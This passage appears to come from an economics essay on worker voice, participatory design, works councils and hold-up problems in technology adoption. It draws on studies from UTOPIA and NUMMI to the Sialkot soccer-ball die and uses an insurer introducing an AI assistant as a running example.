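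The project produced requirements for a text and image system that a Swedish supplier was developing, and the newspaper *Aftonbladet* ran a pilot of the image-processing part. Lundin reports that unions also used the project's specifications, published in 1983, when they bargained over new equipment. But the prototypes never really reached the market. Ehn, who led the project, attributes this partly to technical weaknesses and a shortage of capital, but more to British politics. The Greater London Council's enterprise board was backing a London start-up that was building a workstation that could have run the UTOPIA designs, until Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the council. Lundin puts more of the blame on poor cooperation between unions. On either account, the designs depended on a particular group of public and union backers, which few other newspapers had.

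The methods did not depend on this. Anyone can build a cardboard mock-up of a printer in an afternoon, and early testing with users is as useful to a commercial software company as it is to a union. In their 2000 retrospective, *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues wrote that early user involvement had become a standard that most developers at least claimed to follow. The political part of the programme did not spread as well, partly because a company can adopt mock-ups without giving its workers any right to reject the result.

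Bødker lists what tends to go wrong when that happens. Managers select users who have no backing from their colleagues and may not be able to call a meeting in working hours. Those users become committed to the system, and others assume they speak for everyone. She saw some of the difficulty in a later project at a Danish labour inspection office. After staff and researchers had built prototypes and proposed new workstations, headquarters decided to buy standard PCs. The researchers nearly gave up, but they stayed on as consultants and taught staff to adapt the software. An insurer's claims office is in much the same position today if head office has licensed an AI assistant from a large vendor, because the clerks can change the templates and perhaps the prompts, but little else.

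Unions did have one large success in influencing products, which they achieved through the buyers of equipment. Bødker and colleagues report that TCO, a Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, set up a certification scheme for computers and screens. By 2000, more than 100 million people were using equipment with its label, most of them without knowing that the label came from unions.

UTOPIA provides little evidence on productivity. Bødker and colleagues say that productivity did not improve in the early 1980s because production did not change. Management opposed the unions' ideas for the work, and the unions opposed management's technology. Bødker and colleagues saw productivity rise in later projects, when production changed in the direction the unions had wanted and top managers supported it. Lundin cites a 1990 observation that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation to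 a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. But Sweden also had stronger unions and the 1976 law, so the difference can't be attributed to UTOPIA alone.

The typesetters did not speak for everyone either. Göransdotter argues that designing tools for experts was in effect a way to keep unskilled workers out of the trade, and Bødker notes that journalists also had a large stake in the outcome. In the claims office, an assistant designed with experienced clerks could likewise suit them well but be hard for a new recruit to use.

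### Robots, computers and machine tools

If joint design works, technology should bring larger gains where workers have more influence over how to use it. General Motors is a famous example from the 1980s, when it spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment. Its Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with about 260 robots, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the next year that the plant was building cars at roughly half the planned rate.

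Meanwhile, GM and Toyota had reopened a closed GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. Its machinery was unremarkable, and most of its first production workers had worked at the old plant, which was notorious for absenteeism. Under NUMMI's lean production system, teams timed their own jobs, wrote their own job instructions and could stop the line when they found a fault. James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos report in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) that NUMMI needed 19 hours to assemble a car, compared with 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and 16 at a Toyota plant in Japan.

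Framingham was an old conventional plant, so that comparison does not show the effect of robots. NUMMI also differed in many other ways. It built a Toyota-designed car, had Toyota managers in charge and took a different approach to suppliers. The company had promised to try other savings before laying anyone off. Its workers had seen their factory close, which may have made them readier to accept a demanding system. NUMMI is good evidence that a plant could reach high productivity with that workforce and union, and without the latest robots. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from giving workers a say.

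Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked for a broader pattern in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They surveyed several hundred large American firms in 1995 and 1996 about how they organised work, and matched the answers to records of the firms' computers and output from 1987 to 1994. Their measure of decentralised work included self-managing teams, employee involvement groups, and whether workers chose the pace and method of their work. This is closer to worker influence than many of the scales in the personnel literature, but it does not cover who chose the computers.

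They found that computers and decentralised work tended to go together, and that computers contributed more to output where work was decentralised, as complementarity predicts. In an earlier article, *Beyond the Productivity Paradox* (1998), Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that firms with both were about 5 percent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without reorganising could do worse than firms that did neither. The main weakness is that the researchers measured the organisation of work only once, after the years for which they had output data, so they could not see whether a firm's computers became more productive after it decentralised. Well-managed firms may also have been better at both using computers and decentralising work.

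For *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (2007), Ann Bartel, Casey Ichniowski and Kathryn Shaw surveyed 212 American valve-making plants about their equipment and practices in 1997 and 2002. They asked how long each plant took in both years to set up the machine, cut the metal and inspect the part for a given product. This compares each plant with itself, like the before-and-after estimates for the steel lines. Plants that bought new computerised equipment became faster at all three stages. They also moved towards customised valves, which makes sense because a shorter setup makes it cheaper to switch between products.

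When plants introduced the new equipment, their demand for operators with technical and problem-solving skills also rose, and they adopted personnel practices that supported those skills. This shows that plants changed the work and the technology together, but not how much output a plant would lose by buying the machines without involving operators in the decisions.

### What AI studies vary

The most relevant large study of AI concerns training. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. It estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4 percent and increased wages, without reducing employment in the short run. The productivity gains came from capital deepening, meaning more capital for each worker,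 and were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms.

To get round the selection problem, the researchers matched each European firm to similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would adopt AI. This helps because a European firm's good year cannot have caused the American firms to buy AI. The method can still go wrong if European firms of the kinds that adopt AI in America would have become more productive anyway.

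The paper also finds that firms gained more from AI when they also invested in software and data or in workforce training. heise online's *Economically significant* presented training as particularly decisive, but the paper's summary gives software and data equal weight. The American comparison helps to explain which firms adopted AI, but firms chose their own training budgets, so better-run firms may have both trained more and used AI better.

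Even if training caused the larger gains, training workers is different from giving them a say. The insurer could train all hundred clerks well on an assistant that they would all have advised against buying. The two often occur together, because workers' representatives tend to press for training when new technology arrives, and clerks who understand the software can give better advice about it. Researchers therefore can't separate the effects of the two using studies that record only training.

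*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. on how people use AI once they have it. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, randomly assigned 194 pairs of employees to two groups. Every pair had access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and half an hour to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Pairs in one group could work however they liked. Pairs in the other had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and then tell Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

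The pairs with the routine did much worse. Their documents scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the pairs who chose their own method. Only 71 of the 97 pairs with the routine produced a document, while 93 of the other 97 did.

Some of that gap may have causes other than the routine itself. The free pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, although the largest time-of-day effects that Farach and colleagues found in earlier research are only about a third the size of this gap. The AI model that graded the documents also tended to give longer ones higher scores, and adjusting for length shrinks the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. In addition, many pairs could not get the video meeting to work. Pairs who followed the routine as intended still averaged only 12.5, but they were a self-selected minority. The routine probably did harm, but it is less clear how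 much of the harm came from its steps and how much from trying to set up a video call under time pressure.

The free pairs could choose their own method for one task, but they had no part in choosing Copilot or in writing a routine for anyone else, so the result is not evidence that worker voice helps. Nor is it evidence against standard procedures. NUMMI's procedures were strict, but its teams wrote them, used them every day and changed them when they failed, whereas the Gap employees first saw theirs with thirty minutes to finish. Groups can also work well with AI. Farach and colleagues cite a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams using AI performed best.

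Later in the day, each employee worked alone on a second task. Those who had followed the routine received training that presented AI as a "thought partner", while the others learned Copilot's features. The thought-partner group's average score was slightly higher, 18.1 against 17.3 out of 20, but the difference was not statistically significant. A larger share of that group got full marks (77 percent, against 62), but the researchers chose that measure after seeing how many documents had reached the maximum. More than half of the thought-partner group submitted nothing, so this result is weak evidence.

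After the first task, the two groups gave similar ratings to the experience and to Copilot's helpfulness, despite the large difference in the quality of their documents. A workshop in which clerks help design an AI tool could likewise please everyone without improving the tool. Co-design studies therefore need to measure the work itself, such as claims settled correctly per hour, as well as what people thought of the process.

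Evidence of that kind is scarce. The best-known AI productivity experiments vary whether workers have an AI tool, and the Gap experiment varied the instructions for using it. The Oxford project on works councils and AI will not finish until 2028.

An employer with many offices could run a useful test sooner. The insurer, for example, could give every claims office the same assistant and training. In half of the offices, chosen at random, clerks would write the rules for using the assistant, including when to overrule a proposed payout. Each remaining office would get the rules that one of these offices wrote. Both halves would work under the same sets of rules, so better rules alone could not explain a difference in output. A difference could still arise because clerks follow rules more willingly when they wrote them, or because the rules suit the claims their own office handles. To separate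 these explanations, the insurer would also need to record how often clerks in each office broke the rules, and why.

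## Why worker voice might raise productivity, and how the claim has been tested

An employer that lets clerks write the rules for an AI assistant is counting on them to reveal what they know about the work, and they may have good reasons not to. Worker voice is any means by which workers tell their employer what they know or want and can influence its decisions. The argument that it raises productivity has five premises:

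1. Workers know things about production that managers do not.
2. They keep some of this to themselves when sharing it could cost them pay or jobs.
3. A channel that protects them makes them share it.
4. Managers act on what they hear.
5. The gain exceeds the cost, including the time that consultation takes.

The argument fails if any of these is false. For example, if clerks speak freely to a manager who has no power over the software, their suggestions will not raise productivity.

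Worker voice might raise output by drawing on what workers know about production, but it might also reduce resignations, even if workers have no special knowledge. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave or complain. If complaining works, fewer of them should leave, so the employer keeps experienced staff and spends less on recruitment and training.

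### Why workers keep quiet

Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, imagine an employer that asks workers how much pay they would give up for a fringe benefit. Some love the benefit and would give up a lot for it, while others only like it. If the employer knew who loved it, it could give them the benefit and cut their pay until they were barely willing to stay. The workers who love it therefore claim only to like it, and the employer learns nothing. Both sides lose, because these workers and the employer would have preferred a deal with more of the benefit and less pay. Workers will answer honestly only if they have a guarantee that the employer will not use their answers to take the whole gain.

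The same thing could happen if the insurer asked its clerks how many minutes the AI assistant saves on each claim. A clerk who answers "ten" might expect a higher quota or job cuts. "Two or three" is a safer answer, and the manager can't easily check it.

### Soccer balls in Sialkot

Factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million soccer balls a year. Most balls are made of 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Pentagons don't fit together as neatly as hexagons, so cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent of each sheet of pentagons. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues designed a die that packs the pentagons more tightly, yielding about 272 per sheet instead of 250. They estimated that the die reduced total costs by about 1 percent, in an industry where profit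 margins average 8 percent. The median firm could save about $413 a month.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die and a demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. Fifteen months later, only five of those firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it. They asked the firms that were not using the die why, and ten of the 18 that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it.

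The cutters' pay explains why. More than 90 percent of firms paid them by the piece, and the new die slowed them down. In later tests, cutting a sheet took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds with the new die, compared with about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. The owner would gain from the saved material, but the cutter would lose pay because each sheet took longer. One large firm that had not received a free die bought 40, and it paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

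Some cutters also misled their employers. One told the research team privately that he could get 10 to 12 extra pieces from a sheet, but when the owner came in and asked, he answered "only 2 to 4 extra panels."

Owners took the cutters' advice even though they presumably knew that cutters dislike slow dies. Atkin and colleagues explain this with a model in which the cutter knows how good a new die is and the owner does not. Both want to adopt a fast die and reject a slow one that saves nothing. They disagree only about a slow die that saves material. The owner therefore does better by following the cutter's advice than by ignoring it, even though this means missing some dies worth having.

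To test whether pay was the obstacle, the researchers ran a second experiment in September 2013 with the 31 firms that were still in business. They reminded all the owners of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. In 15 randomly chosen firms, they also offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die well. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 with the bonus offer had adopted it, and none of the other 13 had.

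These numbers are small, but Atkin and colleagues compared the result with every possible way of dividing the firms into the two groups, and none would have produced a larger effect. They also considered whether the bonus had simply covered the cost of switching. If that cost were high enough to explain why so many firms passed up these savings, a payment of about $320 per firm, including a little for overheads, would probably have changed few decisions. They could not entirely rule out that the money made owners take the die more seriously.

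The bonus did not protect the cutters' piece rates, and only one firm reported changing pay because of the die. Pentagons account for about a third of the cutting, so at the speed measured in the tests a cutter would lose roughly 8 percent of his earnings. The bonus of a month's pay would cover that loss for about a year. One cutter turned the offer down because he did not expect to be paid for the extra panels and thought the money was not worth "all the tensions in future."

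An earlier invention supports the explanation based on pay. In 1994 firms began using a die that cut two pentagons at once, which made cutters faster. All 14 owners who could remember when they adopted it did so within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance.

This is the best evidence that workers withhold what they know when sharing it would cost them money. Ten of 22 owners reported asking their head cutter whether to adopt the die. All three firms whose cutter recommended it went ahead, while four of the six whose cutter advised against it did not. These cutters had more influence over technology than many works council members have, and some used it to keep out a useful tool. Asking workers for advice can therefore slow adoption if they expect to lose from the new technology. Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics*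 that employers who want truthful advice about new technologies may need to ensure that workers share in the benefits.

An AI assistant could give clerks a stronger reason to keep quiet than the die gave cutters. The die threatened part of a cutter's pay but not his job, and would have slightly increased demand for cutters. A month's pay is unlikely to persuade a clerk to be candid if she expects the software to replace her.

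Owners could have solved the problem themselves by paying more per ball cut with the new die. When Atkin and colleagues asked why they had not, owners most often said that workers would then expect extra pay in future. Cutters overwhelmingly said it was not their place to suggest how the owner should pay them. An elected representative might have made the suggestion for them.

### What a works council could add

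A council can also help workers believe what managers tell them. In one of Freeman and Lazear's models, a firm sometimes faces bad times and will then close unless everyone works fast. Workers would rather work fast than lose their jobs, but they can't see the accounts, and a manager who wants more effort has a reason to say times are bad even when they are good.

Suppose that working at a normal pace is worth 10 to a worker, working fast is worth 8, and losing the job leaves her with 2. If times are good with probability *p*, refusing to work fast gives her 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, while always working fast gives her 8. She will refuse if *p* is above (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. At a firm that does well 80 percent of the time, workers would therefore ignore management's warnings, and the firm would close in bad times even though everyone would have preferred to save it. A council with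 the right to inspect the accounts can confirm when the danger is real. Managers interviewed by Freeman and Joel Rogers liked councils for this reason, and one called them "more credible than management" when the news was bad. A claims office would have the same problem if the insurer announced that the office must automate or close.

Workers on a council may also think of solutions that managers have missed. One large company in the interviews told its council how much it had to save to keep an engineering facility open, and left the workers to plan the savings. They made some schemes work that management had thought infeasible.

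Consultation takes time, though, and nearly every manager in the interviews called the delay a major drawback. Freeman and Lazear compare the decision to consult with that of an American football team that needs a touchdown with 30 seconds left. If the players stop to confer, they have time for one play instead of two. Suppose conferring produces a plan with a 50 percent chance of success, while each play without it has a 29 percent chance. The chance that at least one of two such plays succeeds is 1 − 0.71² = 49.6 percent, so conferring is just worthwhile. Consultation is more worthwhile when each side knows something relevant that the other does not, and less so when a manager can usually guess what the workers would say.

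A council can also give an inaccurate picture of workers' views. If 60 percent of workers favour one of two options, a council of five workers chosen at random will have a majority for the other about 32 percent of the time.

If councils are useful, it is fair to ask why employers don't set them up voluntarily. Freeman and Lazear's answer is that power affects how the two sides divide the surplus as well as how large it is. They assume that some power for workers improves decisions, while too much leaves management without enough control. These invented figures show the consequences:

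| Council's power | Total surplus | Workers' share | Workers receive | Employer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 10 | **90** |
| Weak | 120 | 20% | 24 | **96** |
| Moderate | 130 | 30% | 39 | **91** |
| Strong | 110 | 45% | 49.5 | **60.5** |

A moderate council creates the most value, but the employer prefers a weak one and the workers prefer a strong one. Suppose that running any council also costs 10. After that cost, the employer would receive 88 with a weak council (80 percent of 110) and 84 with a moderate one (70 percent of 120). It receives 90 without a council, so it sets up none, even though a moderate council would raise the total from 100 to 120.

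In general, if *x* is the council's power, *R*(*x*) the surplus and *s*(*x*) the workers' share, the employer maximises [1 − *s*(*x*)]*R*(*x*). At its preferred level of power,

*R*′(*x*) = *s*′(*x*)*R*(*x*) / [1 − *s*(*x*)].

The right-hand side is positive because the workers' share rises with their power, so the surplus is still growing when the employer would stop giving them more power.

This is a reason for the law to require councils, but legislators can't use it to work out how much power to give them, since they can't observe *R*(*x*) either. Workers' power could also reduce the surplus through hold-up, in which employers invest less because they expect workers to claim part of the return. Freeman and Lazear suggest that councils fit best where employers and workers settle most pay outside the company. The council then has little effect on how the surplus is divided, so both sides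 want it to be as large as possible.

American history fits the model reasonably well. In the 1920s many large companies set up their own councils, which at their peak covered about 10 percent of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Most employers later abandoned them. When business worsened, many firms withdrew the councils' limited powers and cut wages and jobs without involving them. Councils that an employer can close at will give workers little protection when business is bad.

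### Tests of worker voice

Researchers have since tested several ways of giving workers a voice. Three of the studies below are randomised trials, and the Finnish study examines a change in the law.

| Workplace | What workers gained | Productivity | Quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing factory, China | Weekly group discussions | 10.6% higher | 15% quit in the 12 weeks after the trial, against 23% |
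| Two garment factories, India | Anonymous text messages to the personnel department | No change | About 10% lower |
| Car maker, China | Ratings of their managers | 2.3% higher for teams, little change for individuals | 6.2 percentage points lower |
| Firms with 150 or more employees, Finland | Representatives on boards or advisory councils | Higher | No effect on voluntary departures |

None of the four studies tested workers' influence over new production technology. The Indian messaging tool was new software, but the workers kept making garments the same way. The soccer-ball experiment involved a new production tool, but it varied a bonus rather than a channel for worker voice.

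The largest productivity gain came from one of the cheapest changes, a weekly discussion among workers. *Having a voice in your group* (Wu and Paluck, 2022) studied 1,752 workers in 65 sewing groups. Each morning a supervisor normally lectured the group on working methods and set everyone's production goals. For six weeks, 31 randomly chosen groups replaced one lecture a week with a 20-minute discussion. A research assistant invited the workers to talk about their work and set their own goals, while the supervisor stayed quiet. In the other 34 groups, an assistant watched the usual meeting and took notes. The discussion groups' higher productivity lasted for nine weeks after the discussions ended. Twelve weeks after the trial, 85 percent of workers in the discussion groups were still employed there, compared with 77 percent in the others.

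A gain of a tenth seems large for two hours of talk spread over six weeks. When Wu and Paluck described the two kinds of group to American employees, 55 percent predicted that the participatory one would be less productive. But the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the result held up under several measures of output. It remains unclear which part of the meeting mattered, because the discussion both let workers speak and replaced a lecture. The assistants also encouraged one set of groups while silently taking notes on the other, which could have affected both. The study covered only one factory, where workers earned more for every extra piece they sewed. They might have responded differently if the whole gain had gone to the employer.

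In India, Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues (2022), in *Sotto Voce*, tested a channel that offered more protection. About 7,000 workers could text their factory's personnel department anonymously, and the researchers randomly chose half of them for a 45-minute training session in using the tool. Only about 5 percent of the trained workers reported using it. Even so, the trained group missed about 5 percent fewer days of work than the other half and was somewhat less likely to quit, though the effect on quitting was only marginally significant. The researchers suggest that workers valued knowing they could complain if they needed to. They estimate that the tool cost the firm about $16,500 and saved it about $25,000 in absences and recruitment.

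Productivity did not change, and the researchers could rule out an effect of 2 percent or more. But the trial was not well suited to finding gains from better information. Trained and untrained workers sat on the same production lines, so if a message led a manager to fix a problem on a line, both groups would benefit and comparing them would not show the gain. The messages also ranged from canteen food to sexual harassment, and solving such problems may matter a great deal to workers without speeding up production.

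Knowledge at Wharton describes the experiment at the Chinese car maker, by Jing Cai and Shing-Yi Wang, in which workers rated their managers for eight months on qualities such as fairness and openness to suggestions. For the first six months, the ratings affected the managers' bonuses, raises and chances of promotion. Managers encouraged workers more and criticised them less, and kept this up after the ratings stopped counting. Quitting fell by about half. Wang attributes the teams' higher productivity to lower turnover, since new workers need time to learn the job. This supports Hirschman's argument better than the argument about hidden knowledge.

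Finland provides the best evidence on formal representation. A 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representatives on company boards or advisory councils, mainly to improve communication with management. Using difference-in-differences, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) found in *Voice at Work* that the law raised labour productivity. The gain was probably modest, since an earlier version of the paper (2021) describes the law as having "slightly raised" productivity. Firms also dismissed fewer workers, but voluntary departures did not change. Other aspects of job quality improved slightly at most.

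In Finland, productivity rose but resignations did not fall, which is almost the reverse of the Indian results. The recession at the time may explain some of the difference, because few people quit when other jobs are scarce. The type of voice also differed. A representative on an advisory council can discuss the company's plans, whereas a text message about the canteen probably has little to do with them. A 2008 law introduced shop-floor representation, which the firms in the main study already had, but its effects were more limited, so a legal right to representation does not guarantee a gain.

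### Better information, or being heard?

The sewing groups are the most useful case for understanding why voice might work, because Wu and Paluck measured several possible explanations. They found no sign that the discussions spread useful knowledge. Workers in the discussion groups knew no more sewing techniques than the others and were no better informed about whom to call when a machine broke. The time groups spent solving problems was not significantly related to their output.

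The time workers spent voicing opinions was related to output, even when they were talking about something other than production. Groups also did better when the supervisor encouraged people to speak, and worse during the trial when the supervisor interrupted. Wu and Paluck think that having a voice may itself have motivated people. But these are correlations within the discussion groups, and the amount of talking was not randomly assigned, so groups that were already working well may simply have talked more. Neither workers' reports of how much voice they had nor their job satisfaction predicted productivity, which weakens the idea that feeling heard made them work harder.

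The discussions seem to have raised productivity, but probably not for the reason given in the five premises. They also offered workers no special protection, since the supervisor was in the room. In India, workers had anonymity, but the researchers found no gain in output. Neither trial supports the full claim that protected workers share more of what they know and that this raises productivity. The Finnish evidence comes closer. Finland's law was designed to improve communication, and productivity rose afterwards, but the researchers did not observe what representatives told managers.

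Sharing information may matter more when the technology is new. Each sewing worker had her own task, and experienced workers had presumably found most of the tricks already. Wu and Paluck suggest that sharing information could help more where everyone is working on the same problem. For example, if a hundred clerks had just received the same AI assistant and one noticed that it misreads handwritten medical notes, the other 99 could use that warning the same day.

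The distinction affects what an employer should do. If the gain comes from information, the insurer needs to ask the clerks before it configures the software, and it needs someone who can act on their answers. If the gain comes from being heard, a friendly weekly meeting might raise output at little cost, even if the insurer never acted on what the clerks said. But such meetings would give workers little influence, and they might stop raising output once the clerks noticed that their suggestions changed nothing.

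Two J-PAL trials should add evidence on elected representatives. *Designing Effective Worker Voice Institutions* describes a trial of workplace dialogue programmes, including cooperation committees, in 180 Asian factories that supply the shoe company New Balance. It assigns 108 factories to start in 2025 and 2026 and uses the other 72 for comparison. Some of the 108 also receive extra monitoring and training for their elections. The second trial, *Voting for Voice*, covers 5,000 workers in 140 production teams at two Chinese manufacturers. Randomly chosen teams elect representatives to a committee, and the researchers also vary how competitive the elections are. Both trials measure productivity and retention. Neither project description mentions new technology, so the results may show whether elected committees help in general but not whether they help when an employer introduces AI.

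### Pay and productivity in American factories

Trials in a handful of companies can't show how common worker voice is or who usually benefits from it. The best source on both questions is a study by Dylan Nelson and Nathan Wilmers, who used a US Census Bureau survey of 30,000 manufacturing establishments. According to MIT Sloan's *The Effects of Worker Voice on Manufacturing Pay and Productivity*, they linked the survey to records of workers' earnings and compared factories that used production workers' input more with those that used it less.

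Factories that used workers' input had 16 percent more revenue per worker and paid 3.6 percent more on average, Vereckey reports in *For manufacturers, listening to workers pays off in productivity*. About 62 percent of the workplaces reported using workers' input daily, but only a fifth of manufacturers had several channels for it. Union membership was associated with a pay gain about twice as large as the one associated with using workers' input, and Wilmers does not regard such input as a substitute for a union.

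This is a correlation, and although Nelson and Wilmers controlled for characteristics such as workers' education and the workplace's profitability, the selection problem remains. The 16 percent gap is larger than the gain in any of the trials, as one would expect if it partly reflected better management. Revenue per worker, which Huselid's study also used, is a rough measure of productivity.

Even so, the pay results suggest why employers might not consult workers. In *Earnings Effects of Direct Worker Voice in Production*, Nelson and Wilmers attribute a third of the pay premium to higher productivity and two thirds to workers' greater bargaining power, though some of the two thirds could reflect skills missing from the data. If the estimate is roughly right, a worker whose knowledge the company uses can ask for more money, and a manager may prefer not to depend on her. This is close to Freeman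 and Lazear's prediction that employers will give workers less influence than would maximise the total gain.

### When the employer keeps the knowledge

An employer could also use a suggestion scheme to collect the knowledge that makes workers hard to replace. Atkin and colleagues trace descriptions of workers' fear of this back at least to the 1890s, when Frederick Taylor wrote about workers on piece rates. A worker who finds a faster method earns more until the employer notices and lowers the rate, after which everyone has to work faster for the same money. Workers who expect this hide their methods from the employer.

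Nelson and Wilmers tested this possibility and found evidence against it, since factories that used workers' input paid more. This is somewhat reassuring for people who still work there. But average wages don't include people who have lost their jobs, and a factory that replaced its less skilled workers might report higher average pay as a result. The finding also comes from manual production, where the company still needs someone to carry out a good idea. A press operator who suggests a better place for the parts racks is still needed to run the press. Wilmers thinks front-line manufacturing workers are fairly well protected from AI because they mostly work with their hands.

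Office work may be different, because an employer can use a record of someone's work to train software that does the same work. If a clerk corrects the assistant's draft letters, her corrections improve the letters now and may also help the insurer send letters without her next year. Meta has collected such records by recording its employees' clicks and keystrokes, which did not depend on employees volunteering what they knew. There is no evidence yet that anyone has lost a job because of the recordings.

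Recording work weakens the economic case for giving workers a voice. The soccer-ball cutters had influence because the owner relied on what they reported. An employer that can observe the work directly has less reason to offer anything in return for an honest account of it. But recording is an imperfect substitute for that account, because a log shows that a clerk overruled a payout but not necessarily why. Clerks who know the log may be used to train their replacement could also stop correcting errors they have no duty to correct.

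An employer could answer the objection by promising workers a share of the savings, or that nobody will lose a job because of what they reveal, but it would be hard to make them believe it. In the model that Atkin and colleagues use, an owner who promises a higher piece rate for using a new die has a reason to break the promise once the cutter has shown that the die works. The insurer would have a similar reason after its clerks had spent a year correcting the assistant, because it would already have the corrections and keeping the clerks would still cost money. A manager's assurance at a workshop is therefore worth much less to the clerks than a contract they can enforce.

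## Whether worker power discourages investment in new technology

Worker power may discourage investment through the hold-up problem. Once an insurer has paid for new software, clerks with enough bargaining power could demand a large share of what it earns, and an insurer that expects this may not buy the software. The insurer may therefore need an enforceable promise before it invests, just as clerks may need one before they reveal what they know. The economist Paul Grout modelled the hold-up problem for unions and employers in 1984, and it is still the standard economic argument that worker power slows technological change.

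### Splitting 130 or splitting 30

Suppose a machine costs 100 and brings in 130. If workers can capture half the return after the firm has bought it, the firm keeps 65, which is 35 less than it paid. A firm that expects this does not buy the machine, and the workers get nothing. If the two sides agree beforehand to split the net gain of 30, the firm buys the machine, the workers get 15, and the firm keeps 115, which is 15 more than it paid.

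The workers would gladly have promised to take only 15. But once the firm has paid 100 for the machine, it can't get that money back by refusing to run it, so the workers can bargain over the whole 130. Unless a contract binds them, the firm has little reason to believe their promise.

How much this matters depends on how much of the price the firm could get back. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, use a version of the model in which the firm can threaten to sell the machine, so workers get a share only of the return above its resale value. If the machine costs *c* and would resell for *c*′, and workers take a share φ, the firm buys only if the return is at least

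*c* + (*c* − *c*′) × φ / (1 − φ).

When workers take half, φ / (1 − φ) equals 1, so the return must cover the price plus what the firm would lose on resale.

| Resale value of a machine costing 100 | Return needed before the firm buys |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 50 | 150 |
| 70 | 130 |
| 100 | 100 |

The firm would therefore buy the machine that returns 130 if it could resell it for at least 70. It would buy a machine that returns 220 even with no resale value. Hold-up mainly threatens purchases that are moderately profitable and hard to reverse. A monthly licence for an AI assistant is easy to cancel, so the insurer's risk is in the money it spends connecting the assistant to its claims records, cleaning up the data and training the clerks.

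### Talking before the purchase

Employers sometimes keep a technology project quiet until they have signed the contract, so that nobody can interfere. If the model is right, this can backfire, because the first serious negotiation then comes after the employer has spent the money. In the German survey, works councils took part in introducing new technology more often than in planning it, which by the same reasoning is bad for employers as well as workers.

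Early talks help only if the agreement lasts. A contract could fix the workers' bonus for the life of the machine. Repeated dealings can also help, because a firm whose workers take 65 from one machine may never buy another. Jäger and colleagues show that the hold-up prediction can reverse if workers bargain over investment and wages together. They also cite surveys of plant agreements in which workers often pushed for guaranteed investment in their existing plant, presumably because a plant that gets no new machines is more likely to close.

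### Delay, vetoes and meeting time

Suppose the AI assistant would save the insurer €40,000 a month after running costs. A four-month negotiation would then cost €160,000 in lost savings. The negotiators' time would cost another €24,000 if ten people each spent 40 hours at €60 an hour. Delay may matter more for AI than it did for machine tools, because a product that the insurer will replace in two years has less time to recover its cost. But a better or cheaper version may come out during the talks, or the negotiators may find a serious fault before the insurer signs.

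Workers' representatives can also use their power to delay as leverage on other subjects. A works council that can withhold consent to the assistant's monitoring functions could ask for up to €40,000 in, say, extra overtime pay in return for agreeing a month sooner, even if it has no formal right to negotiate pay. The agreement can also be hard to change once signed. The CHRO Association, an employer-side group, warns in a guide to German AI agreements that they bind the employer for a set term and take months to terminate.

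Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that conflicts over AI typically arose where management did not regularly involve the works council, as happened in about half of the companies. The two sides argued over the length of pilots, outside experts, performance monitoring and data handling. In 2025, 28 percent of councils reported disputes with management over what counts as AI, up from 22 percent a year earlier. These disputes may be partly about money, because German law lets councils bring in an AI expert at the company's expense, which 17 percent had done. Late consultation may cause conflicts over AI, but managers may also avoid councils they already find difficult.

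### Unions that bargain over pay

Hold-up should be worst where workers can strike and negotiate pay directly with the firm that buys the machine. Many American unions can do both, and some of the evidence most favourable to the theory comes from the United States. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) cites older studies by Connolly, Hirsch and Hirschey (1986) and Hirsch (2004) that found lower investment under unions. Cardullo and colleagues (2015) found the effect particularly in industries where firms could recover less of what they spent on capital, as the theory predicts. Selection may explain part of this pattern, since Ichniowski found traditional union-style personnel systems in declining American industries, where firms might have invested little anyway.

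Other researchers have looked for hold-up without finding it. Card, Devicienti and Maida (2014) tested for it especially directly, using workers' earnings and company accounts from the Veneto region of Italy. Workers earned more when their firm had more to share, but their pay depended on what was left after the firm covered the full cost of its capital. In the example, they would be splitting the 30, which leaves the firm with a reason to invest.

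A change in Norwegian tax law provides cleaner evidence on how firms respond to stronger unions. In *How Do Firms Respond to Unions?*, Dodini, Stansbury and Willén (2023) studied an increase in the tax deduction for union dues, which made membership cheaper, especially in occupations with high dues. Many firms had higher membership than they would have had without the change, and labour costs generally rose with it. According to MIT Sloan's *How Norwegian Businesses Respond to Increases in Unionization*, the average private firm reduced employment and output in response, and its profits fell slightly. This supports the worry that stronger unions can cause a business to shrink.

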